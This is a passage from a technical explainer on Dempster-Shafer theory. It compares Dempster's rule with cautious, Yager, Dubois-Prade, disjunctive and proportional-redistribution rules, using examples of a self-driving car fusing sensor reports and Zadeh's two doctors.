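The order in which the car combines the reports doesn't affect the final masses, so it can update its beliefs whenever a report comes in, without storing the earlier ones. If it combines "motorbike" and "pedestrian" first, the whole conflict of 0.3375 appears at once, and the car rescales before it uses the "dynamic" report. If it starts with "dynamic" and "motorbike", the conflict appears only with the third report. A sensor that has switched itself off can also stay in the calculation as a report of pure ignorance, which changes nothing because every set keeps its mass when we intersect it with the whole set.

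A further property makes the rule easier to analyse. The commonality of a set A, written Q(A), is the total mass of the sets that contain all of A:

Q(A) = sum of m(B) over all B that contain A

The intersection of two sets contains A exactly when both sets contain A. For any nonempty A, the combined commonality is therefore just a product, with the same rescaling as before:

Q(A) = Q1(A) × Q2(A) / (1 − K)

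For a single state, commonality and plausibility are equal. The three reports give "dynamic pedestrian" plausibilities of 1, 0.25 and 1, so its combined plausibility is 0.25/0.6625 = 0.377. For "dynamic motorbike" they are 1, 1 and 0.55, which gives 0.55/0.6625 = 0.830. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* (2018) recommends converting masses to commonalities first when there are many sources.

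Bayes' rule follows from this product. Suppose that one of the two mass functions is a probability distribution p, with all its mass on single states. Combining it with any other mass function gives another probability distribution, in which the probability of each state x is proportional to

p(x) × Pl(x)

where Pl(x) is the plausibility of x on the other evidence. This has the form of Bayes' rule, "prior times likelihood", with plausibility in the place of the likelihood. If the other evidence puts mass 1 on a set B, then Pl(x) is 1 inside B and 0 outside it, and the result is the ordinary conditional probability given B.

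Suppose that 60 per cent of the objects crossing at a certain junction are pedestrians, 10 per cent are motorbikes and 30 per cent are something else. If we leave movement aside, the two classifier reports give these types plausibilities of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375 before rescaling. Multiplying each plausibility by the type's frequency gives 0.15, 0.055 and 0.04125, which rescale to probabilities of 0.61, 0.22 and 0.17. The reports alone gave a pedestrian a belief of 0.170 and favoured a motorbike, but with the frequencies included, the car should probably brake at this junction.

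In Bayesian terms, the report "motorbike, 0.75" multiplies the odds of a motorbike against any other type by 1/0.25 = 4, while "pedestrian, 0.45" multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 1/0.55, or about 1.8. An engineer can check these factors against recordings. If the classifier outputs "motorbike" 20 times as often for motorbikes as for other objects, the factor should be 20 and the mass 0.95.

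### What does a belief of 0.170 mean?

Under the derivation from witnesses, 0.170 is the probability that the car's evidence establishes that there is a pedestrian. Most people who build cars would rather know the probability that there is one. For every belief function, there is a family of probability distributions that give each proposition at least its degree of belief, and the lowest probability the family gives a proposition is exactly that belief. This may seem to justify treating the belief and the plausibility, here 0.170 and 0.377, as bounds on the unknown probability that there is a pedestrian.

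The car's reports show why the compromise fails. If they were bounds, the probability of a pedestrian would be at least 0.45 and the probability of a motorbike at least 0.75. No distribution satisfies both, since the two add up to 1.2. Dempster's rule still returns a range for the pedestrian, from 0.170 to 0.377, which lies entirely below the pedestrian report's lower bound of 0.45. A sound way of combining true bounds might narrow the original range, but it could never produce values outside it.

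Consistent bounds also cause problems. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990) prompted Shafer's response, and others have used the three prisoners puzzle to show this. One of Art, Bob and Carl, chosen at random, will be executed. The guard knows who it is, and agrees to tell Art the name of one other prisoner who will go free. He names Carl.

To apply Dempster's rule, we write each state as a pair of the condemned prisoner and the guard's answer. The random choice puts mass 1/3 on "Bob condemned, guard names Carl", 1/3 on "Carl condemned, guard names Bob" and 1/3 on the set of two states in which Art is condemned, because we don't know whom the guard would name in that case. The guard's actual answer puts mass 1 on "guard names Carl". The product for Carl being condemned falls on the empty set, and the rule gives Art and Bob each a belief and a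 plausibility of 1/2 of being condemned.

Now compare this with the possible probabilities. Let q be the chance that the guard names Carl when Art is condemned. The probability that Art will be executed, given the answer, is then

(q/3) / (q/3 + 1/3) = q / (1 + q)

This probability is 0 if q is 0, 1/3 if the guard tosses a coin, and 1/2 if q is 1, so the correct bounds are 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives the single value 1/2, which would be right only if the guard were known always to prefer naming Carl. By symmetry, it would also have given 1/2 if he had named Bob. Art's belief in his own execution would therefore rise from 1/3 to 1/2 whatever the guard said. Pearl objected that if a belief is certain to rise, it should already have the higher value.

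Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, also computer scientists, traced problems of this kind to a confusion between two uses of belief functions. The first use is as a generalised probability, which sets lower bounds. People using it this way should condition every distribution in the family on new information, which gives the range from 0 to 1/2 for Art. The second use is to represent a piece of evidence that turns one probability distribution into another, as the classifier reports did with the frequencies at the junction. Dempster's rule is a sensible way to combine evidence in this second sense, but it goes wrong when people apply it to bounds.

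Shafer chose the name "belief function" to keep people from reading Dempster's lower probabilities as bounds, and he denies that there is usually anything for them to bound. The 0.9 for Betty is how often witnesses like her are reliable, whatever they are talking about, so it doesn't measure how often trees fall on cars. For the event A that a tree fell on his car, Shafer says "There is no P(A)", because there is no class of similar occasions to count. When Pearl asks why anyone should care about the probability that the evidence proves a claim, instead of the probability that the claim is true, Shafer answers that sometimes nobody can construct a convincing value for the second.

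He replies that the rule does not apply to the prisoners. Its independence condition also requires that nothing systematically biases how the two pieces of evidence interact, but the guard's answer always leaves Art among the candidates. Ordinary Bayesian conditioning on "Carl will go free" is wrong for the same reason and also gives 1/2. He adds, following Nic Wilson, that families of distributions do not satisfy Pearl's demand either. Conditioning the family replaces a probability of exactly 1/3 with the range from 0 to 1/2, whichever name Art hears.

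Shafer's reply works well for Betty and less well for a car. A manufacturer with a large fleet can count how often the object turned out to be a pedestrian when the classifiers produced roughly these outputs. That frequency could be below 0.170, and might be close to 0 if riders without helmets cause most cases of this pattern. Shafer says that a system in repeated use under fairly constant conditions can build up records whose frequencies serve as rational degrees of belief. He sees a role for belief functions where different records bear on different parts of a problem. For example, the manufacturer may have good statistics on the movement sensor and on each classifier, but too few cases of this combination of outputs.

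Smets, whose transferable belief model does without underlying probabilities, blamed Shafer for some of the confusion, because Shafer modelled beliefs without probability theory in his 1976 book but brought in random sets and upper and lower probabilities in later papers. Shafer objected that a theory without standard examples gives its users nothing to calibrate their numbers against, and that Smets had no justification for the rescaling step. Engineers have reason to side with Shafer, because they need a basis for the 0.45 and can test whether a source is trustworthy in 45 per cent of such cases.

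### When the reports are not independent

Pinto Prieto lists the need for independent reports among the main limits on the rule's use. This condition is easy to violate in a car. Suppose two classifiers read the same camera image and each reports "motorbike, 0.75". Dempster's rule gives a belief of 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.9375. But a misleading image, perhaps one with glare, may make both classifiers fail together. The belief should still be 0.75 if they always fail together, because the second report adds nothing, and 1 if they never do, because one of them is always right. The rule's answer is correct only if the failures are independent.

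The error also affects other propositions. When the car adds the duplicate report from the same image to its three original reports, the conflict rises from 0.3375 to 0.9375 × 0.45 = 0.42. The belief in a pedestrian falls from 0.170 to 0.028/0.578, or about 0.05, and the plausibility of a pedestrian falls from 0.377 to 0.11.

Bias in the choice of what to report can cause similar errors, as in the guard's answer to Art. For example, a safety module might be designed never to rule out a pedestrian and always to rule out either "motorbike" or "other". If the three types are equally common, Dempster's rule raises the probability of a pedestrian from 1/3 to 1/2 for every object the car encounters.

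Thierry Denœux's cautious rule (2008) is for sources whose independence is in doubt. To see how it works, call the number w = 1 − s the doubt that a report with certainty s leaves. For two reports that support the same set, Dempster's rule multiplies the doubts. The cautious rule takes the smaller one:

| Two reports of "motorbike" | Doubts | Dempster's rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.9375 | 0.75 |
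| 0.75 and 0.60 | 0.25 and 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

In both rows the cautious result is the lowest belief compatible with the two certainties. It is right if the weaker source is trustworthy only when the stronger one is. *Inter-Domain Fusion for Enhanced Intrusion Detection in Power Systems* (2021), which applies the rule to detecting attacks on electricity grids, justifies it by the principle of least commitment. The rule selects the least committed of the mass functions that contain at least as much information as each source.

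More complicated mass functions must first be broken down into simple reports. For example, the masses from the camera with the fogged lens, 0.6 on "pedestrian", 0.3 on "pedestrian or motorbike" and 0.1 on the whole set, are what Dempster's rule gives for two simple reports, "pedestrian, 0.6" and "pedestrian or motorbike, 0.75", whose doubts are 0.4 and 0.25. If a classifier that reads the same image reports "pedestrian, 0.45", its doubt is 0.55. The smaller doubt for "pedestrian" is still 0.4, so the cautious rule leaves the camera's masses unchanged. Dempster's rule would multiply 0.4 by 0.55 and raise the belief in a pedestrian from 0.6 to 0.78.

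In general, the doubt for a set A is a product of commonalities:

w(A) = product of Q(B)^e over all B that contain A

where the exponent e is 1 if B has an odd number of states more than A, and −1 if it has an even number more, including none. The formula requires some mass on ignorance, since otherwise it would divide by 0. Some mass functions have doubts above 1 for certain sets, and these do not correspond to any ordinary report. The cautious rule still takes the smaller doubt for each set and then combines the resulting simple pieces. *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources* notes that this decomposition makes the cautious rule slower than plain multiplication.

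The cautious rule has two drawbacks for the car. First, it corrects only for repeated support, not for other kinds of dependence. If the two classifiers read the same image but one reports "motorbike, 0.75" and the other "pedestrian, 0.45", neither supports the other's set. The smaller doubts are therefore still 0.25 for "motorbike" and 0.55 for "pedestrian", and the answer is the same as with Dempster's rule. Second, the cautious rule discards real confirmation. Two independent cameras that each report "pedestrian, 0.45" justify a belief of 0.70, but the rule keeps it at 0.45, which makes the car less likely to brake.

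An engineer who knows why two sources might fail together can do better by including the cause in the model. Suppose that the image misleads every classifier with probability 0.2, and that otherwise each classifier fails independently with probability 0.0625. Each one is then trustworthy with probability 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.75, as before. Both fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0625 × 0.0625 = 0.203, so the second classifier raises the belief in a motorbike from 0.75 to 0.797, a much smaller increase than Dempster's rule would give. Estimating the shared 0.2 requires recordings on which both classifiers ran, which a manufacturer normally has.

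### Cars that relay reports

Vehicles that exchange beliefs by radio can count the same evidence twice even if they share no sensors. Suppose car A detects a motorbike with belief 0.75 and sends this to car B, which has no evidence of its own. B now has a belief of 0.75 and sends it back. If A treats B's message as independent, its belief rises to 0.9375. A sends the new value to B, which combines it with its existing 0.75 and reaches 0.984. When B sends that value back, A's belief rises to 0.999. After two round trips, a single observation has produced near certainty because each car treats the other's messages as independent evidence.

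The cautious rule prevents this. *Combining partially independent belief functions* (2015) lists three relevant properties of the rule: the order of the reports doesn't matter, nor does their grouping, and combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged. However often the report travels between A and B, and by whatever route, both cars keep a belief of 0.75. The drawback is again that the belief stays at 0.75 even if B sees the motorbike for itself and reports it with the same certainty.

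Cars can keep the added support from independent reports if they forward the original reports, each labelled with its source car and time, instead of their combined beliefs. A receiver then drops the duplicates and applies Dempster's rule to the rest. This takes more bandwidth and still doesn't account for dependence between different observations, such as when glare affects two cars' cameras.

Dempster's rule multiplies commonalities, so two cars that exchange only combined beliefs can also remove each other's contributions by division. Before B replies, it can divide its commonalities by the ones A sent and rescale, which leaves only B's own evidence. This works as long as A's report left some mass on ignorance. With three cars it may fail, because B may receive A's report a second time through C and cannot tell how much of C's belief came from A.

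## Handling reports that contradict each other

The car's two classifiers contradict each other, but each assigns some mass to ignorance, so Dempster's rule can still treat either of them as worthless. The rule behaves very differently when contradictory sources assign no mass to ignorance. Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who invented fuzzy logic, showed this in 1979 with a medical example. Xu, Yang and Wang describe how his example set off a long debate and led to a series of rival rules.

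### Zadeh's two doctors

A patient has meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. One doctor gives meningitis 0.99 and a tumour 0.01. The other gives concussion 0.99 and a tumour 0.01.

| | Concussion, 0.99 | Tumour, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Meningitis, 0.99** | Empty, 0.9801 | Empty, 0.0099 |
| **Tumour, 0.01** | Empty, 0.0099 | Tumour, 0.0001 |

Two doctors each assign 0.01 to a tumour and 0.99 to a diagnosis the other rules out, so the conflict between their reports is 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining 0.0001, all of which supports the tumour, by 0.0001. This gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The result would be the same if each had assigned the tumour 0.4 or 0.000001 and the rest to their conflicting diagnoses.

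Rolf Haenni replied in 2005 that the fault lies in the modelling. The R Project's *Zadeh Example*, which documents a software package for belief functions, supports this view. Each doctor's masses sum to 1, with none assigned to ignorance. If masses describe partially reliable witnesses, as Shafer reads them, this means that neither doctor can be wrong. The first gives concussion a plausibility of 0 and the second does the same for meningitis, so only the tumour is left. The rule's answer would be correct for two laboratory tests that never err, one excluding concussion and the other meningitis. A Bayesian who starts from equal odds and treats the two diagnoses as independent evidence reaches the same answer, because further evidence cannot raise a probability of 0.

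Real doctors make mistakes, and Shafer's theory has discounting for this purpose. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.9, the first report becomes 0.891 on meningitis, 0.009 on a tumour and 0.1 on ignorance, and the second changes in the same way. The table gives the combined masses for several reliabilities:

| Reliability of each doctor | Meningitis | Concussion | Tumour | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
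| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9999 | 0.330 | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.000 |
| 0.999 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

The tumour ranks first only if each doctor is unreliable in fewer than about one case in 10,000. Nobody would assume this of a doctor whose colleague has just given a different diagnosis. The last row is nearly the same as the result for Betty and Sally, the witnesses who disagree about the fallen tree.

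Supporters of Dezert-Smarandache theory, a rival approach, reject this reply. According to *DSmT*, Haenni solved a modified example and left Zadeh's original open. This is true, since discounting changes the inputs, but the original inputs describe infallible doctors, for whom the original answer is right. Zadeh's example is still a good warning to engineers, who often feed a network's softmax scores straight into Dempster's rule. If a motorbike classifier outputs 0.99 for "motorbike", 0.01 for "other" and 0 for "pedestrian", and a pedestrian classifier outputs 0.99 for "pedestrian", 0.01 for "other" and 0 for "motorbike", the car becomes certain that the object is neither a motorbike nor a pedestrian.

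Smets responded by dropping the closed-world assumption. The 0.9999 then stays on the empty set, where it may mean that the patient has a fourth illness, and the tumour keeps a mass of only 0.0001. This helps a doctor who looks at the masses, but not a system that uses them to make a decision, because the pignistic probability divides by 1 minus the mass on the empty set, which brings the tumour back to 1. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, makes this criticism and advises against the method when the conflict is high. *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) argues that rescaling hides the conflict, and proposes possibility theory, which describes each hypothesis by how possible and how necessary it is. But a system that uses Dempster's rule already has to calculate the conflict, and could report it with the result.

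### Does the problem need high conflict?

If extreme conflict were the only source of trouble, a car could refuse to use the rule whenever the conflict was high. Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, constructed an example in which this doesn't help. Here it is with the car's object types. One classifier gives 0.75 to "motorbike" and 0.25 to "motorbike or other". A second gives 0.1 to "pedestrian", 0.5 to "motorbike or other" and 0.4 to ignorance. The conflict is only 0.1, and the combined masses are

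m(motorbike) = 0.75 × (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.75
m(motorbike or other) = 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.4) / 0.9 = 0.25

which is just the first report again. If the second classifier instead gives 0.8 to "pedestrian" and 0.1 to each of the other two sets, the conflict rises to 0.8 and the result is still the first report. Tchamova and Dezert call this the "dictatorial power" of one source. They assume that the sources are independent, equally reliable and both informative, so they think both opinions should affect the result.

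Tchamova and Dezert see no reason why the first classifier's exclusion of a pedestrian should constrain the second. The first has only partial knowledge, so its exclusion is true only relative to its own evidence. This answers the obvious defence that the first classifier gives "pedestrian" a plausibility of 0, so if we trust it fully, the second can only tell us something we already know.

They are right about real classifiers, but that means the first classifier's report should never have excluded pedestrians completely. If we discount that report to a reliability of 0.9, the second classifier's report affects the result. Belief in a pedestrian becomes 0.011 when the second classifier gives "pedestrian" 0.1, and 0.286 when it gives 0.8. An alarm for high conflict is not enough, since the conflict in the first case was 0.1. The car should also check whether any report gives a state a plausibility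 of 0.

A new combination rule doesn't necessarily help with this. In *Imprecise Belief Fusion Facing a DST Benchmark Problem*, Aragão and Alcântara (2024) replace Dempster's rule with one that first splits the masses among the single states. They consider it a success that the result is no longer identical to the first source's report. But the state that the first source excluded still gets 0, whatever the second source reports.

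Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, tested the example with a simulated electrical circuit. It had three lamps, one for each illness, and two branches, one for each doctor. In their version of the example, each doctor assigns 0.9 to one illness and 0.1 to another. The first branch alone sent about 32.5 milliamps through the meningitis lamp and 3.6 through the tumour lamp, and the second sent the same amounts through the concussion and tumour lamps. With both branches on, the meningitis, concussion and tumour lamps received about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 of the current. The researchers concluded that Dempster's rule disagrees with the physical process of fusion.

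The circuit adds currents, so its output must be close to the average of the two reports. Other physical set-ups multiply. Suppose a beam contains three colours in equal amounts. One filter lets through 90 per cent of the red, 10 per cent of the blue and no green, and a second lets through 90 per cent of the green, 10 per cent of the blue and no red. If the beam passes through both, only blue light comes out, as in Dempster's rule. We can't learn from either device how to reason about a patient who has exactly one of three illnesses.

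*On The Validity of Dempster-Shafer Theory*, by Dezert, Tchamova and a colleague, concludes more moderately that the rule suits only a certain type of situation, which still needs to be identified. The derivation from witnesses largely identifies it. The list of states must be complete, and each source must be either trustworthy or uninformative, independently of the others and with a known probability of being trustworthy.

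### Other places to put the conflict

The alternative rules multiply the masses as Dempster's rule does, and most differ only in where they assign the products that fall on the empty set. Let c(A) be the sum of the products m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose intersection is A. Then c(empty set) is the conflict K.

**The unnormalised rule** of the transferable belief model keeps every product where it falls:

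m(A) = c(A) for every A, including the empty set

Like Dempster's rule, it assumes that the sources are independent and reliable, but it allows for the true state to be missing from the list.

**Yager's rule** moves the conflict to ignorance:

m(A) = c(A) for every nonempty A short of the whole set
m(all states) = c(all states) + K

Ronald Yager proposed a rule for combining reports in 1987. It assumes that the list of possible answers is complete and that nothing can be learned from sources that contradict each other.

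**The disjunctive rule** uses unions instead of intersections:

m(A) = sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose union is A

It requires only that at least one source is reliable, without assuming which. The price is that the results are vague.

**The Dubois-Prade rule** uses the intersection when two sets overlap and the union when they don't:

m(A) = c(A) + sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all disjoint B and C whose union is A

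Didier Dubois and Henri Prade's 1988 combination rule assumes that both sources are reliable if they agree, and that at least one is reliable if they contradict each other.

**Proportional conflict redistribution**, the rule that Dezert's group prefers, returns each conflicting product to the two sets that caused it, in proportion to their masses. For two sources,

m(A) = c(A) + sum over all B disjoint from A of [ m1(A)² × m2(B) / (m1(A) + m2(B)) + m2(A)² × m1(B) / (m2(A) + m1(B)) ]

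It assumes that a contradiction discredits neither source and that the more confident one deserves the larger share.

This is how the rules deal with Zadeh's doctors:

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | Tumour 1 |
| Unnormalised | Tumour 0.0001, empty set 0.9999 |
| Yager | Tumour 0.0001, ignorance 0.9999 |
| Disjunctive and Dubois-Prade | Meningitis or concussion 0.9801, meningitis or tumour 0.0099, concussion or tumour 0.0099, tumour 0.0001 |
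| Proportional redistribution | Meningitis 0.4999, concussion 0.4999, tumour 0.0003 |
| Average of the two reports | Meningitis 0.495, concussion 0.495, tumour 0.01 |

*A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* works through the 0.9 and 0.1 version and judges the Dubois-Prade result more informative than Yager's. It would probably be more useful to a hospital too, because "meningitis or concussion" tells the staff which tests to order next, while near-total ignorance adds nothing to what they knew when the patient arrived. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* notes that proportional redistribution behaves much like an average, as the last two rows show.

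### The price on the car's reports

Of the car's three reports, only "motorbike" and "pedestrian" contradict each other, and both are consistent with "dynamic". But if the car combines all three reports at once with Yager's rule, its belief in "dynamic" falls from 0.900 to 0.596. The conflict of 0.3375 is the total mass of the cases in which both classifiers are trustworthy, and the movement sensor is also trustworthy in nine tenths of that mass. Yager's rule moves all of the conflict to ignorance, so the car loses 0.304 of its support for "dynamic".

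Suppose the car combines "motorbike" with "pedestrian" first. The 0.3375 then goes to ignorance before the movement sensor is involved, and when the car adds "dynamic, 0.9" nothing conflicts with it. Belief in "dynamic" is 0.9, so the order makes a difference of 0.304. Here are the beliefs for all the rules:

| Rule | Dynamic, all at once | Dynamic, with that report last | Pedestrian, all at once | Pedestrian, with "dynamic" last |
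|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| Unnormalised | 0.596 | 0.596 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Yager | 0.596 | 0.900 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dubois-Prade | 0.596 | 0.900 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.726 | 0.900 | 0.189 | 0.239 |

(For proportional redistribution with three reports at once, the table uses the version that Martin gives, known as PCR6, which splits each conflicting product among all three sources.)

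The unnormalised rule does not depend on the order, and dividing its beliefs by 0.6625 gives Dempster's values. The disjunctive rule gives nothing useful here because each report puts some mass on the whole set, and the union of the whole set with anything is the whole set. Only the product of the three certainties, 0.304, goes to a smaller set, which contains every state except "other static object". The mass on ignorance already accounts for the chance that a report fails, and the disjunctive rule accounts for it again, so it discards almost all the information in the reports.

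If a car uses Yager's rule to combine reports as they arrive, its belief that the object is moving depends on whether the movement sensor reports before or after the classifiers. The car could store every report and recombine them all when a new one arrives, but then it always ends up with the 0.596.

A better solution is to combine the reports question by question. The classifiers report the type of object, and the movement sensor reports its motion. The car can combine the reports on each question with whatever rule suits that question, then join the two results with Dempster's rule. No conflict arises at that step, because every type on the six-state list occurs both static and moving. If a second movement sensor reported "static", the car would deal with that disagreement when it combined the motion reports. With the Dubois-Prade rule for the type, the car has a belief of 0.9 that the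 object is moving, 0.8625 that it is a pedestrian or a motorbike, and 0.371 that the car may drive on. Dempster's rule gives 0.560 for driving on.

Proportional redistribution makes the car more cautious, since it raises the belief in a pedestrian to 0.239 when the type is settled first, but it is unclear why the belief should be that particular number. The rule splits the conflict in the ratio of the certainties, 0.75 to 0.45, or 1.7 to 1, whereas in the derivation from witnesses, the odds that only the motorbike classifier is trustworthy, rather than only the pedestrian classifier, are 0.4125 to 0.1125, or 3.7 to 1. Xu and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all the alternatives to Dempster's rule are non-probabilistic. Redistribution has the advantage of giving an answer even when Dempster's rule is undefined. If the first classifier in Tchamova and Dezert's example is combined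 with a source that gives "pedestrian" a mass of 1, redistribution gives "pedestrian" a mass of 0.63.

Averaging the masses is the simplest alternative. It never makes a source conflict with itself, and Martin lists it among the options for dependent sources. But averaging the car's three reports gives a belief of 0.3 in "dynamic" and 0 in "the car may drive on", because it never intersects "dynamic" with "motorbike". It weakens the evidence in one report even when that evidence is only missing from the other reports, not contradicted by them.

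### Measuring disagreement

Several newer methods adjust the combination to the level of conflict. The adaptive rule that Martin describes mixes the disjunctive result with the unnormalised one, using the weights

K / (1 − K + K²) for the disjunctive result
(1 − K) / (1 − K + K²) for the unnormalised result

This is Dempster's rule at K = 0 and the disjunctive rule at K = 1. For the car's two classifiers, K = 0.3375 and the weights are 0.43 and 0.85. The weights add up to more than 1 because the unnormalised result has only 0.6625 of its mass on nonempty sets, and the rule drops the rest. *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting* (2026) similarly combines a cautious term with a weighted consensus term, and the balance between them depends on the overall conflict.

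Such methods depend on how well they measure conflict, and K measures it poorly. Suppose two cameras both give 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "motorbike". Their reports are identical, but two of the four products of their masses, each 0.25, fall on the empty set, so K is 0.5. This is higher than the K of 0.3375 between the car's classifiers, which contradict each other.

A camera's report can contradict itself if it splits its mass between incompatible answers. Martin uses the term auto-conflict for the mass that lands on the empty set when a report is combined with copies of itself. For a report that puts 0.5 on each of two incompatible answers, the auto-conflict is 0.5 with two copies, 0.75 with three and 0.998 with ten. *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm* points out that the mass on the empty set tends to 1 as a system combines more reports, so a high value may mean a real problem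 or simply many reports.

Daniel (2011) therefore distinguishes the internal conflict of a single belief function from the conflict between two of them. A simple way to see the difference is to compare K with the auto-conflict of each report:

| Pair of reports | K between them | Auto-conflict of each |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras, both 0.5/0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The car's two classifiers | 0.3375 | 0 |
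| Zadeh's two doctors | 0.9999 | 0.0198 |

The cameras' reports conflict with each other no more than each report conflicts with itself. All of the conflict in the classifiers' reports, and nearly all of it in the doctors' reports, is between sources rather than within a single source's report.

Another approach is to measure the distance between two mass functions. The usual choice is Jousselme's distance, whose square is

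d² = ½ × sum over all A and B of (m1(A) − m2(A)) × (m1(B) − m2(B)) × |A and B| / |A or B|

where the final fraction is the number of states in both sets divided by the number in either. The distance between identical reports is 0, as it should be. But the distance between "pedestrian, 0.45" and a report of total ignorance is 0.37, although a source that knows nothing contradicts nobody. Distance measures difference, and reports can differ a great deal without contradicting each other.

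Martin proposes five requirements for a measure of conflict: it should never be negative, never exceed 1, be the same in both directions, be 0 between identical reports, and be 0 exactly when one report is included in the other. To meet them, he multiplies the distance by 1 minus a degree of inclusion, which reflects how many focal sets of one report lie inside focal sets of the other. In the light version, a focal set counts as included if any focal set of the other report contains it. This makes the conflict between the car's two classifiers 0, because each has some mass on the whole set, which contains every focal set. The strict version compares every pair of focal sets. It gives 0.63 × 0.5 = 0.32 for the classifiers and 0.74 for Zadeh's doctors, which seems reasonable. Martin says researchers have not agreed on a measure.

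Where no recordings with known answers are available, Martin suggests estimating each source's reliability from its conflict with the others, for example as

r = (1 − Conf^λ)^(1/λ)

where Conf is the conflict, between 0 and 1, and λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The system then discounts each source by its r before it applies any rule. This can pick out one bad sensor among many good ones. With only two sources the conflict is the same for both, so the method discounts them equally and cannot tell which is wrong. It also favours majorities. If two cameras run the same software and mistake the same riders for pedestrians, a correct radar would be the odd one out and lose most of its influence.

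Martin and his colleagues limit the influence of a majority when there are many sources. They group simple reports by the set they support and multiply the doubts within each group. If α is the group's share of all the reports, the group's final doubt is 1 − α + α × (that product). Ten reports of "motorbike, 0.75" and two of "pedestrian, 0.45" then enter the final combination as a motorbike report of 0.83 and a pedestrian report of 0.12. Dempster's rule would have combined the ten motorbike reports into near certainty. The method assumes that most sources are reliable, which makes more sense for a crowd of human informants than for the three sensors on a car.

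### What a conflict can reveal

Martin notes that conflict between reports can indicate inconsistency, for instance in databases. The car can use it in the same way, so reducing the conflict is not always the aim.

Suppose one cell in a robot's map has mass 0.8 on "occupied" and 0.2 on ignorance, and the next scan gives it 0.7 on "free" and 0.3 on ignorance. The conflict is 0.56, and Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.55 in "occupied" and 0.32 in "free". Both reports may have been correct at the time, because a pedestrian may have stood there and then walked away. The rule assumes that both reports describe the same state of the world, so it would leave an obstacle on the map that is no longer there. A change from occupied to free suggests that something has left, and the opposite change suggests that something has arrived. In either case, it is better to discount the old evidence heavily.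 An error in the robot's estimate of its own position can produce the same conflict, but it would appear along the edges of all the walls, not in a small cluster of cells.

Conflict may also mean that the sensors are observing different objects. *Practical Uses of Belief Functions* (Smets, 1999) describes an application that uses contradictions between sensors to work out how many objects are present. If a pedestrian is standing beside a parked motorbike, a car's classifiers may both be right, in which case combining their reports would be a mistake.

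A faulty sensor, a missing hypothesis and a gap in the training data cause different patterns of conflict over time. A broken camera conflicts with every other sensor, whatever the object. If a state is missing from the list, as with the fallen crate, sensors that normally agree conflict over one kind of object. A gap in the training data, as with the helmetless rider, also causes conflict over one kind of object, but always between the same two classifiers, and the true state is on the list. These cases can't be distinguished from a single conflict of 0.3375. A manufacturer that logs conflicts across its fleet could sort them by sensor and by type of object, and then look at the recordings.

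Using conflict as an alarm requires a threshold, and *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* asks whether it makes sense to reject a result at a conflict of 0.7001 and accept one at 0.6999. Every alarm on a continuous scale has this property. A more serious problem is that ten identical 0.5/0.5 reports would exceed a fixed threshold of 0.7, while Tchamova and Dezert's example would not. It is better to compare each conflict with the auto-conflict of the reports and with the conflict values the same sensors usually produce on objects they identify correctly.

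### Choosing a rule

Martin writes that no rule is best for everything and recommends choosing the rule whose assumptions hold. El-Mahassni's *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (2019) turns this into three questions for analysts who fuse reports of cyber attacks. If the list of states may be incomplete, they should use the unnormalised rule. If the list is complete but at least one sensor is unreliable, they should use the disjunctive rule. If neither applies, they should use Yager's rule when the reports conflict and Dempster's when they don't.

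These questions are a good start, but the last one would restrict Dempster's rule to cases without conflict, where Yager's rule gives the same answer. For the car, that restriction would lose the 0.304 of belief in "dynamic". The choice of rule makes less difference in El-Mahassni's own example, where the conflict is 0.17. Dempster's rule favours the second of three types of attack by 0.43 to 0.42, the disjunctive rule favours the first by 0.38 to 0.37, and Yager's rule gives a tie.

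There is also a theoretical reason to deal with reliability before choosing a rule. Dubois and Denœux proposed a general scheme in which a source may be irrelevant, so that its report establishes nothing, or untruthful, so that its report has to be reversed. Pichon proved that if these defects are independent across the sources, the scheme gives the same result as correcting each report separately and then applying the unnormalised rule. Discounting is the special case in which sources may be irrelevant but never untruthful. A procedure for the car might therefore run as follows:

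1. Check that the reports are about the same object at the same time. If they aren't, don't combine them.
2. Look for any report that gives a state a plausibility of 0. Unless the sensor really cannot be wrong about this, discount it.
3. Ask whether the true state could be missing from the list. If so, add an "other" state, or use the unnormalised rule and treat mass on the empty set as an alarm.
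4. Group the reports by the question they answer, such as type or motion, and combine within each group first.
5. Within a group, use Dempster's rule if the sources are independent and there are recordings from which to estimate their reliabilities. If they may share errors, use the cautious rule or model the common cause.
6. If the reliabilities are unknown, or if they come from conditions unlike the present ones, use the Dubois-Prade rule for contradictory reports.
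7. Test the chosen rule on recordings by the decisions it leads to, including how often the car brakes for nothing and how often it fails to brake.

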